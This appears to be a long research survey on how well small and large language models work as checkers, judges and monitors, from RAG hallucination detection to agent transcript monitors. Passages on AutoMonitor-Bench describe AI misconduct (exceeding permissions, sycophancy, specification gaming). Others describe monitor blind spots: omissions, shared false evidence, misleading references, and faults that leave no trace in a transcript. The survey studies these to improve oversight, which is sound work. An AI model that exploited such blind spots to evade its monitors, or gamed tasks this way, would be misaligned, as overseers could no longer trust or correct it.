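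Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the evidence that the shorter window cut off, but that doesn't quite explain the low recall. A checker without the evidence for a claim should call the claim unsupported, so losing half the document should cause more false alarms and leave recall high. The answer comes last in the input, so the cut at 8,000 tokens may have removed it. The shorter model could then have found errors only in the 5% of inputs that fitted, which is close to the 6% it did find. If so, the comparison measures the effect of how they cut the input, not the value of reading all of it.

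The checker's results are modest. A recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50 imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of what it flagged was supported. A separate experiment suggests one reason is that the encoder has trouble using most of a long document, even when the document fits in its context window. When the encoder had to fill in a word from an earlier copy of it, it was reliable up to a distance of about 2,000 tokens and struggled from 4,000.

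### Splitting the answer into claims

*ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Deepchecks, a company that evaluates applications built on language models. The system keeps an encoder with a 512-token window and selects the text that goes into it. It splits the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens, and a small classifier drops greetings, titles and other text that asserts nothing. The system then cuts the source text into passages and retrieves the most relevant ones for each claim, as many as fit in the window. For each pair of claim and passage, an inference model estimates the probability that the claim follows from the passage. A formula combines these scores and gives extra weight to the low ones, so a single unsupported claim can give the whole answer a low score.

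The system reached an F1 of 0.72 on RAGTruth with published components, and 0.83 with Deepchecks' own inference model and other refinements. A prompted GPT-4-turbo reached 0.63, and RAG-HAT, a much larger model trained on RAGTruth's training data, reached 0.84.

Deepchecks' F1 of 0.83 is not quite comparable with the other methods' figures. RAGTruth has three tasks (answering questions, summarising news and turning data into prose), and Deepchecks' overall precision and recall are exactly the plain averages of its results on the three. The other methods' overall figures are not plain averages and seem to come from pooling all the answers. Pooling Deepchecks' results with the task weights implied by the other methods' figures gives an F1 of about 0.78, just behind LettuceDetect at 0.79. That is still good for a small model that was not trained on the data.

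It did worst at checking prose written from data, with a precision of 64% and a recall of 82%. GPT-4-turbo had the same precision and caught every bad answer, probably because it flagged nearly every answer. Gerner and colleagues blame the difficulty of splitting formatted data into sensible passages.

Checking claims separately seems to help small models. In *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, Cheung (2025) used Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters and MiniCPM with 2.4 billion to check answers about the staff handbook of the retailer Lane Crawford. Cheung gave each model a question, the relevant text and one sentence of an answer, and used the probability that the model's first word would be "yes" as the sentence's score. He averaged the two models' scores and combined the sentence scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. The best F1 for telling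 correct answers from partly correct ones was 0.81, 6.6% better than one small model judging whole answers and 11% better than ChatGPT. But calling every answer correct would have scored 0.67, and Cheung chose the cut-off that gave the best F1. The set had only about a hundred questions, and the text always contained what the checker needed.

Splitting documents into passages can cause errors when the support for a claim is spread across several of them. The Deepchecks method, as Gerner and colleagues describe it, scores a claim against one passage at a time, so if a claim combines facts from two passages, neither may fully support it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a similar rule for research agents. Its checker retrieves the five best 15-sentence chunks and accepts a claim if at least one document supports it.

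### Dividing the document and merging the parts

*Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to use the whole document without a long context window. The model splits the document and the answer into pieces, and a BERT-type encoder turns each piece into a single list of numbers. Another layer compares these lists with one another and learns which pieces matter. The model then merges the lists into one and uses it to make a yes-or-no decision about the whole answer.

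This saves a lot of computation. A standard encoder compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the document's length. Here the final comparison involves only the pieces, about ten of 512 tokens each for a 5,000-token chapter. The drawback is that the encoder has to compress each piece before it receives the claim, so it can't use the claim to select which details to keep.

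The test used chapters from BookSum, a collection of books with expert summaries. The chapters averaged 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o either added an invented sentence or rewrote one so that it contradicted the original. On the 950 test examples, the new model had a balanced accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 54.0% for RefChecker, which uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the claims and check each one. The new model handled 18.6 examples a second, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

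These accuracy figures conflict with others in the same paper. Liu, Halder and colleagues also report a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 73.2% for their model. With errors in 52% of the summaries, that implies a false alarm rate of about 66% and a balanced accuracy of about 54%. The same calculation gives GPT-4o-mini about 52%. By these figures, their model leads by about two points instead of ten, and neither model is much better than guessing. The gain in speed is the same whichever set of figures is right.

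*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests the same idea with a simpler setup, using an encoder that runs on an ordinary processor as the detector. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random bad summary above a random good one, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.567 when the encoder read 800 characters of the source and 0.629 when it read 1,600. Scoring the summary sentence by sentence against chunks of the source took about twenty times the computation and raised the AUC to 0.683, which is still too low for a useful monitor.

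### When a model plants the errors

Researchers plant errors because natural ones take a lot of work to find. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected natural errors from three models for a test set called TRIVIA+ and had trained annotators label every sentence. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each answer needed several.

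Testing a detector on planted errors can overstate how well it catches natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector for several test sets. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors were natural. In their similarity map of the texts, HaluEval's planted errors were separate from the correct answers, while the natural errors were mixed in with them.

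In the BookSum test, experts wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o wrote the planted sentences, so a detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o's prose without looking at the chapter. Liu, Halder and colleagues found that the summaries had a slightly lower perplexity after the changes (18.26 compared with 18.52), meaning that a language model found them more predictable. They took this as evidence of quality, but we would also expect it if the planted sentences were recognisable as machine prose. Running the detector on the summaries without the chapters would show whether it relies on that difference.

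Labels from a model cause a related problem. Chen and colleagues scored a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet against human labels, and its F1 was 0.69. The same verdicts scored 0.93 against labels from a commercial language model. The judge and the labelling model made many of the same mistakes, and the test counted those shared mistakes as correct.

TRIVIA+ also shows that natural errors are harder to find in longer texts. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.73 when the source was under 1,000 characters and 0.50 when it was over 5,000 characters (only about a thousand tokens). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 fell less, from 0.71 to 0.62. The frequency of errors also affects F1 and may differ between the length groups, but this would not explain why the small model's score fell more than the large one's.

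### A claim that needs three passages

Suppose the document assistant from the introduction tells an employee that a supplier may end its contract on 30 days' notice from 1 March. The contract requires 60 days' notice, an amendment reduces this to 30, and a later letter sets the date the amendment takes effect. The monitor needs all three documents to confirm the claim.

Suppose checking an answer requires three passages, and the search finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It finds all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If the verifier is right 90% of the time when it has all three, it has the evidence and judges correctly in about 66% of cases (0.729 × 0.9 = 0.656). Missing passages account for 27 points of the 34-point shortfall, and reasoning errors account for the other 7. A perfect verifier would raise the total to 73%, and a perfect search would raise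 it to 90%.

When a passage is missing, the monitor may still reach the right verdict by luck, but it can also err in either direction. Without the amendment, it will flag the correct answer of 30 days, and it would approve a wrong answer of 60 days because that matches the only passage it has.

A 90% chance of finding each passage is an optimistic assumption. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured search on 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. The ten top-ranked passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. Among questions that require chaining facts together, the top ten contained all the facts for 8%.

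They also counted the facts one by one for a sample of 50 of these questions. The top ten passages contained 50% of the facts, the top hundred 84% and the top two hundred 96%. Reaching the example's 90% would therefore take well over a hundred passages of 256 tokens, so the verifier would again be reading a long document. The assumption of independence is slightly too pessimistic, though. The top ten passages contained every fact for 28% of the sampled questions, whereas independent searches would have found every fact for at most 25%, even if each question had needed only two facts.

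Researchers can separate search errors from reading errors by giving the same model the right documents and measuring how much it improves. When Banerjee and colleagues did this, GPT-5's accuracy on the sampled questions rose from 60% with ten retrieved passages to 86% with all the necessary articles plus 20 irrelevant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 48% to 82% and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 78%. The two conditions differ in more than the missing evidence, since the search had to cover all 609 articles. Still, the 14 to 22% of answers that were wrong even when the model had the evidence are reading errors.

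*RefVerifier* (2026) applies the same method to checking 100 claims that scientific papers make about the works they cite. Each model judged the claims once with the passages known to be relevant and once with the top three passages from the tool's own search. GPT-5.6 Terra did better than the small models at every level of reasoning effort, but cost more. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy depends both on whether the evidence is in the input and on where it is placed.

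### Small and large models on long documents

*LongNovel* (2026) compares small and large models as checkers at four lengths. Its 600 test items are summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters, and half the summaries contain errors. Some errors occurred naturally in model-written summaries, where a panel of three other models identified them. Models planted the rest in human-written summaries. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries. Each source text spans consecutive chapters, so checking a summary often means combining events from several of them. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

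| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 59.8 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

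Without special training, the small open models were at best barely better than guessing, and at 100,000 tokens they did no better than chance. Scores can fall below 50% because a missing verdict counts as an error. Llama-3.1-8B never produced a usable verdict at 64,000 tokens or more, and often wrote a new summary instead of checking the one it was given. MiniCheck, which was built for this kind of checking, scored at chance on the shortest texts and below chance on longer ones.

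The best single model was DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which belongs to its vendor's cheaper tier. The two kinds of small model in this report's definition therefore perform differently on long documents. A cheap commercial model can read 100,000 tokens well, but an open model with 8 or 14 billion parameters cannot do so as released. The differences among the best models are uncertain because the two longest groups have only 100 summaries each. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens runs from 65% to 82%.

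Fine-tuning brought Qwen3-8B level with GPT-5.2, but the training data came from the same process as the test data, including the planted errors, so the result is weaker evidence for small monitors than it first appears. A version trained only on natural errors scored 57.7% at 16,000 tokens, hardly more than the model without fine-tuning, though it reached 71.0% at 100,000. Most of the gain on shorter texts therefore came from training on planted errors, and the HaluEval result gives most reason to doubt gains of that kind.

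*LongNovel* also tests whether splitting the summary and retrieving text for each part can replace reading everything. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81 to 83% but cut the weaker DeepSeek-V3's from 68 to 51%. A summary passed only if every segment passed, and segments were only 75 characters long, so each summary required dozens of decisions. If a summary has 50 segments and the checker correctly passes 99% of faithful segments, it will approve a faithful summary only 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time, and a small checker with a higher error rate would flag almost every summary.

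Banerjee and colleagues tested more directly whether models can combine facts. They hid two sentences in up to a million characters of book text. In one example, the first sentence stated that Stuart had been vegan for years, and the second that brandade is a dish of salted cod. The model had to name the character who cannot eat brandade and cite both lines. Gemini 3 Flash, another model from a cheaper tier, cited each line more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the person 65% of the time but the line about the dish only 21% of the time.

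Among open models, the large GLM-5.2 cited the two lines 79% and 85% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 26% and 29%, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning 12% and 7%. Nemotron, the smallest model in the test, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The models had to answer a question. Checking a claim is somewhat easier because the claim already names Stuart, but the checker still has to find the line about the dish.

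### Memory against the documents

A checker also has to follow the documents when they disagree with what it learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by replacing the second sentence with a false one, such as a statement that falafel contains minced lamb. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) studies cases where a larger model answers from memory and then cites a passage it did not use. To identify these cases, the researchers changed a value in every retrieved passage and looked for answers that still gave the original value. None of those answers followed from the changed passages, so a support checker should have flagged them all.

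An encoder that scores whether a claim follows from a text read only the cited passage and did no better than chance at distinguishing between claims Qwen2.5-7B took from the passages and claims it made from memory. Its AUC was 0.53. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.65, but three other checkers also failed. On average, the encoder gave claims from memory a higher support score (0.33) than claims that came from the passages (0.21).

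The cited passage contained the stated value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the others, so an exact search for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The encoder probably responded to a match in topic, which any citation on the right subject provides. For names, dates and amounts, it makes sense to run an exact search alongside the language model.

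### When the monitor reads the same passages

All three designs compare the answer with the text that the larger model was given. The Deepchecks system does its own search, but only within that text. If the text is wrong, as with the outdated price list described earlier, both models can make the same error. This is in addition to any errors they share because of their training.

The formula from the introduction gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the search misses a crucial passage for 10% of questions, and that both models go wrong whenever they lack it. If the models share passages, φ is 1 and all of these errors, 10% of all answers, go undetected. If the monitor ran its own search with the same miss rate but independent failures, undetected errors would fall to 1% of all answers. A second search of the same document store would leave between 1% and 10% undetected, because both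 searches would struggle to find a passage with unusual wording and neither could find one that nobody had uploaded.

Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, tested what happens when the shared evidence is false. They took 60 questions about company filings and raised or lowered the key figure in the relevant passage by 18 to 27%. Mistral-7B then answered from the altered passage. One check accepted an answer if its figure appeared in the altered passage, and the other only if it appeared in the original. Both checks were programs that match numbers, so the experiment separates the effect of the evidence from the skill of a judge.

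All 60 answers were wrong. The check against the altered passage flagged 35% of them, and the check against the original flagged 77%. The second check flagged every answer the first check flagged, plus 25 more. Any answer that passes the first check and fails the second must contain a figure that occurs only in the altered passage. The first check therefore could not catch answers that repeated the planted figure, and it caught only other mistakes.

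The problem also occurred with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before answering. On 40 of the questions, the shared check flagged 68% of its answers, while the independent check flagged 90%. Repeated sampling did not reveal the false figure. When Mistral answered each question five times, its answers agreed with each other about as often when it was given the altered passage (59%) as when it was given the correct one (55%), but the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to zero.

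Something similar happened in the researchers' own assistant without any tampering. When asked about NVIDIA's revenue, it answered with sample figures for AMD that a developer had left in the system. Its validator compared the numbers with the notes the assistant had used to write the answer, found that they matched, and passed the answer.

The independent check in this experiment was given the correct passage, so the 77% of wrong answers it caught is an upper limit for its method. A real monitor would have to fetch the original filing without relying on the assistant's copy, and many company documents have no second source. A separate search would also make the user wait longer. Even with the correct passage, the check missed 23% of the wrong answers because their figures appeared somewhere in it but were not the ones the question asked for. Catching those errors requires a judge that can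 read the passage and identify which figure answers the question.

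## Judging long reports and agent transcripts

In most of the work described so far, the text being judged was short, even when the evidence was long. But language models also write research reports of many thousands of words, and *agents* (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) leave a transcript of every step. A judge has to read the whole report or transcript, and there may be no single sentence that shows what is wrong.

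### Reports, surveys and reviews

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tests judges on LongJudgeBench, which has 1,944 instances in six datasets, all with expert judgments to compare against. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens, whereas the average response length in seven common test sets for judges ranges from 94 to 446 tokens. Judges score research reports in two of the datasets, rank scientific surveys in a third, choose the better of two creative texts in a fourth, and choose the better of two medical reviews in a fifth. In the sixth, they decide whether a long worked solution reaches the right answer.

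The researchers turned scores and rankings into preferences between two texts, and counted a judge as right if it preferred the same text as the experts. A tie counts as wrong unless the experts also tied the texts. Refusals and inputs too long for the judge also count as wrong, so a score can fall well below 50%. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows how often a judge reversed its choice between two creative texts when the researchers swapped their order.

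| Judge | Average, no help | Correctness, no reference | Correctness, with reference | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.9 | 40.2 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.1 | 70.9 | 82.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 49.8 | 45.9 | 73.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6 | 49.7 | 78.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 53.2 | 82.9 | 43.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.9 | 57.9 | 84.8 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 59.8 | 89.2 | 62.0 |
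| GLM-5.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 82.3 | 17.9 |

The judges' ranking follows neither size nor price. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are both from their vendors' cheaper tiers, but one came last and the other second. GPT-5.2 was the best at checking correctness without a reference but had a lower average than Qwen3-32B. The smallest open model tested has 32 billion parameters, so LongJudgeBench doesn't show how well open models of up to 14 billion parameters judge.

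DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts depend more on the order of the texts than its high average suggests. Each pair appears in both orders and the results are averaged, so a pair on which the judge reverses itself earns half a point. Without those pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 72% of the time and Kimi-K2.6, which reversed itself less often, about 57%. The pairs on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash was consistent were probably easier. Still, running a cheap judge in both orders and trusting it only when the verdicts agree looks worthwhile, if something else can decide the remaining pairs.

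Giving the judges a reference answer helped a lot with correctness checking but little with the other tasks. In correctness checking, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 50% to 79% and GPT-4o-mini's from 40% to 80%, and it cut the gap between the best and worst judge from 31 points to 16. Averaged over all the datasets that have references, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.7%, and about three quarters of that gain came from correctness checking. An expert's survey, for example, is useful for comparison but doesn't settle which of two other surveys is better.

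Rubrics helped most with one of the two sets of research reports, where average accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on that set rose from 38% to 69%, close to the best judges' 72%. But rubrics lowered accuracy on medical reviews and on the content of surveys. Giving judges both a rubric and a reference worked slightly less well than giving them only the reference.

Length explains only some of the difficulty. When the researchers divided each dataset into four groups by length, four of the stronger judges did worse on longer outputs in three datasets but showed no such trend in the other three. In one example that points to a different problem, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The 12,000-token report covered a lot of related software but had only a few sentences about the orientation. Qwen3-Max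 scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### What a clinical note leaves out

The catalyst report failed because content was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice missing content in clinical notes. AI scribes write these notes from recordings of consultations. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

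Every clinician's note that Fox and colleagues audited differed materially from its transcript, so they created their own standard by extracting a list of facts from each transcript and repairing the note to match. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed or one statement added or altered. When they tried to remove a fact, the result failed their checks 44% of the time, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The main test has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 clean notes.

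One GPT-family model judged the notes under eight versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the judge had to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the judge rated the flawed note below its clean copy in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, it did so in 50 to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A Gemini-family judge, tested on two of the versions, showed the same gap.

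In practice, a judge has no clean copy to compare a note with. When judges saw one note at a time, the best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. Two yes-or-no versions that asked about completeness flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues argue that the judge can check a false statement in the note against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Changing the wording, adding votes and having a program rewrite the prompt changed how often the judge raised a flag but didn't make it much better at telling the notes apart.

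Having a model list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note, caught some of the missed omissions. In one version, a model that never sees the note writes the list, another step grades each fact's importance, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that asked for both the list and the check, and left the model room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost.

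The list by itself explains only about a third of the improvement. On a held-out set, a judge that gave one overall score ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. This rose to 63% when the judge had the list of facts in its prompt, and to 79% when it also gave a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts into one score loses most of their information, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. At the same false alarm rate, the averaged score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

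Both methods still miss most omissions, especially when the fact also appears under another heading in the note. Fox and colleagues chose the rules for raising a flag after seeing some of the results, and none of their thresholds carried over to real notes from commercial scribes. The lead author also works for a company that sells evaluation tools. None of the judges was a small model. A small model might be able to look up one given fact, since small judges did well at that kind of comparison in SLMJury, but somebody would have to test it. The model that writes the list needs to be good in any case, because no later step checks for facts it missed.

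### Monitors of different sizes

A monitor has to detect wrong or harmful conduct, which is less clearly defined than a missing fact. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 responses and transcripts, arranged in pairs of one good and one bad for the same task. The bad ones cover three kinds of misconduct: breaking safety rules or exceeding permissions, giving in to a misleading hint (*sycophancy*), and appearing to succeed at a task without achieving its purpose (*specification gaming*).

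The 22 monitors tested were 12 commercial and 10 open models. The open models generally missed more, but size was a poor predictor of performance. Qwen3-0.6B had one of the highest miss rates, while Llama 3.1 raised far too many false alarms at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Of two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, the one trained to reason missed much less. Across all 22, monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

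The table gives results, in percent, for four monitors under two instructions. One instruction required only a yes or no answer. The other also required the monitor to quote evidence for any misconduct it reported. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two error rates.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate, with evidence | False alarm rate, with evidence | Balanced accuracy, with evidence |
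|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 39 | 65.5 | 20 | 36 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 32 | 66.0 | 25 | 50 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 41 | 71.0 | 13 | 53 | 67.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15 | 36 | 74.5 | 7 | 58 | 67.5 |

With the plain instruction, Qwen3-14B, the small open model, did as well as GPT-4o-mini and worse than the other two monitors. When the monitors had to quote evidence, it did best of the four. Both of its error rates fell, while the other three flagged too readily. The instruction therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model.

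None of the four would be practical on its own. If one response in a hundred is bad, then out of 10,000 responses, Qwen3-14B with the plain instruction would correctly flag 70 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 3,900 good ones. Some of those false alarms may be errors in the labels. For the safety questions, the "good" response is whichever of two replies to a harmful request people preferred, and that reply can still be harmful.

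Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on up to 153,581 examples. Training on unsafe code cut its miss rate for unsafe code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on all the data still left that rate at 70%. An 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning can therefore make a monitor of this size better at detecting the kinds of misconduct it was trained on but worse at detecting others.

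*AutoRAS* (2026) reports much higher accuracy and almost no difference between weak and strong monitors. People labelled 100 agent transcripts for nine listed types of failure, which gave 900 yes-or-no judgments. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 94.9% of them and the far stronger GPT-5.4 with 96.4%, at 16 times the cost. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with 96.2% and cost the least. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how many failures each monitor caught, because most transcripts probably show few of the nine types. The monitors also had an explicit list of what to look for, unlike those in AutoMonitor-Bench.

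### Weaker models reading stronger models' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor more to read. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of newer models for signs of cheating on coding tasks. Their results suggested that a monitor can do far better when it sees the reasoning than when it sees only actions and outputs. This comparison doesn't establish how much weaker a monitor can be than the model it reads.

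In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how easily small models could follow the reasoning of twelve open reasoning models, the largest of them far bigger than the small ones. The small models were Llama-3.2-1B, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and OLMo-3-7B. They gave a small model the opening part of the reasoning and checked whether it could finish the problem correctly. They repeated this with longer and longer openings and averaged the results.

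The most accurate writer, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh of the twelve on this measure. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoners tend to be harder for weak models to follow, but the correlation is weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, came first and third. Both write at great length, while GPT-OSS-120B is concise and leaves out steps that a small model may need.

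Small monitors checked mathematics better when the reasoning was easy to follow. When another model planted a wrong answer in the reasoning, the monitors' F1 was 0.93 on Kimi-K2's solutions and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. With natural errors, it was 0.80 and 0.47. The gap for natural errors may be partly an artefact, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to find, which lowers F1. The gap is much smaller with planted errors, which avoid this problem.

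The monitors scored lower on graduate-level science questions, and easy-to-follow reasoning no longer predicted their scores once the researchers controlled for length. A monitor can redo a step of arithmetic from the text, but it can't check a fact it never learned, and neither can a judge without a reference answer.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked more closely at monitors that do have the answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and two language models debating each other looked for the earliest false step in each solution, and the lead author settled the disagreements. They found that 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Eight monitors, from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then judged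 whether each solution contained an error.

The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 63.7% without the answer and 79.6% when they were given it along with a warning that a right answer does not prove the reasoning is sound. All the extra errors they caught were in solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 30 points. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8 points, though with so few cases the true change could be anywhere from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The monitors got better at comparing answers but not at checking the reasoning. Providing a reference in LongJudgeBench probably helped for the same reason.

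Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false answers and told them these were certainly correct. When the false answer matched the solution's wrong conclusion, the share of faulty solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors placed the supposed error in a middle step, so they were faulting correct reasoning. Flagging rates shifted in the same direction for all seven monitors.

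A wrong reference answer is therefore worse than none, and wrong ones are not rare. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

### Telling the monitor what to check

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested two small open models as judges of a simulated customer-support agent. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program planted one fault in each of 300 others, so every label is exact. Four of the six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent may issue the right refund but skip the required eligibility check.

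Given only the customer's request and the final reply, Qwen2.5-14B flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often. For these faults, its input was identical in both cases, so it could not have told them apart.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of the hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100. However, when told to check each step, the model seldom checked the reply itself. The program added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model always flagged one of these promises, but it flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

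Llama-3.1-8B with the same instruction flagged all 100 correct runs, so it was useless as a monitor. It comes from a different family than the larger model, so its smaller size may not be the reason. Even for the larger model, 100 correct runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in twenty were faulty, almost half of the flags would be wrong.

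### A limit set by the transcript

The judge that saw only the reply failed because its input did not contain the fault. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, turns this into a limit on how accurate any monitor can be. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the transcripts that good behaviour produces, and P₁ that of the transcripts from bad behaviour. The *total variation distance* between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of transcripts. It is 0 if good and bad behaviour produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript. Then

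balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

To prove the limit, let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. The monitor correctly judges good behaviour with probability P₀(A) and bad behaviour with probability 1 − P₁(A), so its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)). By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) cannot exceed TV. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly those transcripts that are more likely under good behaviour than under bad behaviour.

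Suppose that 40% of the bad transcripts contain a telltale line that never occurs in good ones, and that the rest look just like good ones. Then TV is 0.4. The best monitor flags the telltale line, so it catches 40% of the bad transcripts and raises no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 70%, exactly the limit. Using a panel of monitors, however many or varied, cannot raise this limit if they all read the same transcript, because the panel's verdict still depends only on that transcript.

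The inequality is a classical result. Xu adds a test in which TV is known exactly and measures how far real monitors fall short. In the test, an assistant serves many customers and states one personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to a different customer. When the wrong customer's detail is also an address, the transcript contains no sign of the mistake, and TV is 0. When it is a different kind of detail, such as a blood type in place of an address, the mistake is obvious and TV is 1. Xu could set TV to any value in between by mixing the two cases.

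At TV = 0, all nine monitors scored about 50%, the best possible result. At TV = 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the monitors averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated detail was of the right kind for the request. The seven monitors tested with and without this instruction stayed at chance at TV = 0, but their average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score.

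The monitors could evidently recognise a blood type, but most did not look for one until Xu told them to. Fox's judges had a similar problem. They had the transcript of the consultation, but they did much better once they were given specific facts to look for.

When a transcript does not contain the evidence, the monitor needs more than the transcript. Xu reran the same request with another customer's data changed and gave the monitor both runs. If the answer changes, it depended on data that should not have affected it. Monitors given both runs averaged 90.0% with a rule for comparing them and 65.8% without one. When they had to imagine the second run, they stayed at chance. They rarely recognised that a single transcript was not enough to decide a case, and chose the option to say they could not verify it only 12.6% of the time.

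Xu found no relation between a monitor's general capability and its shortfall, but with nine models, only a very strong relation could have been detected. The work has a single author, the conversations are mostly artificial, and the models range from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current models. Newer models may need less prompting to notice a blood type in an address field. The gain was also measured for only one added instruction on one task.

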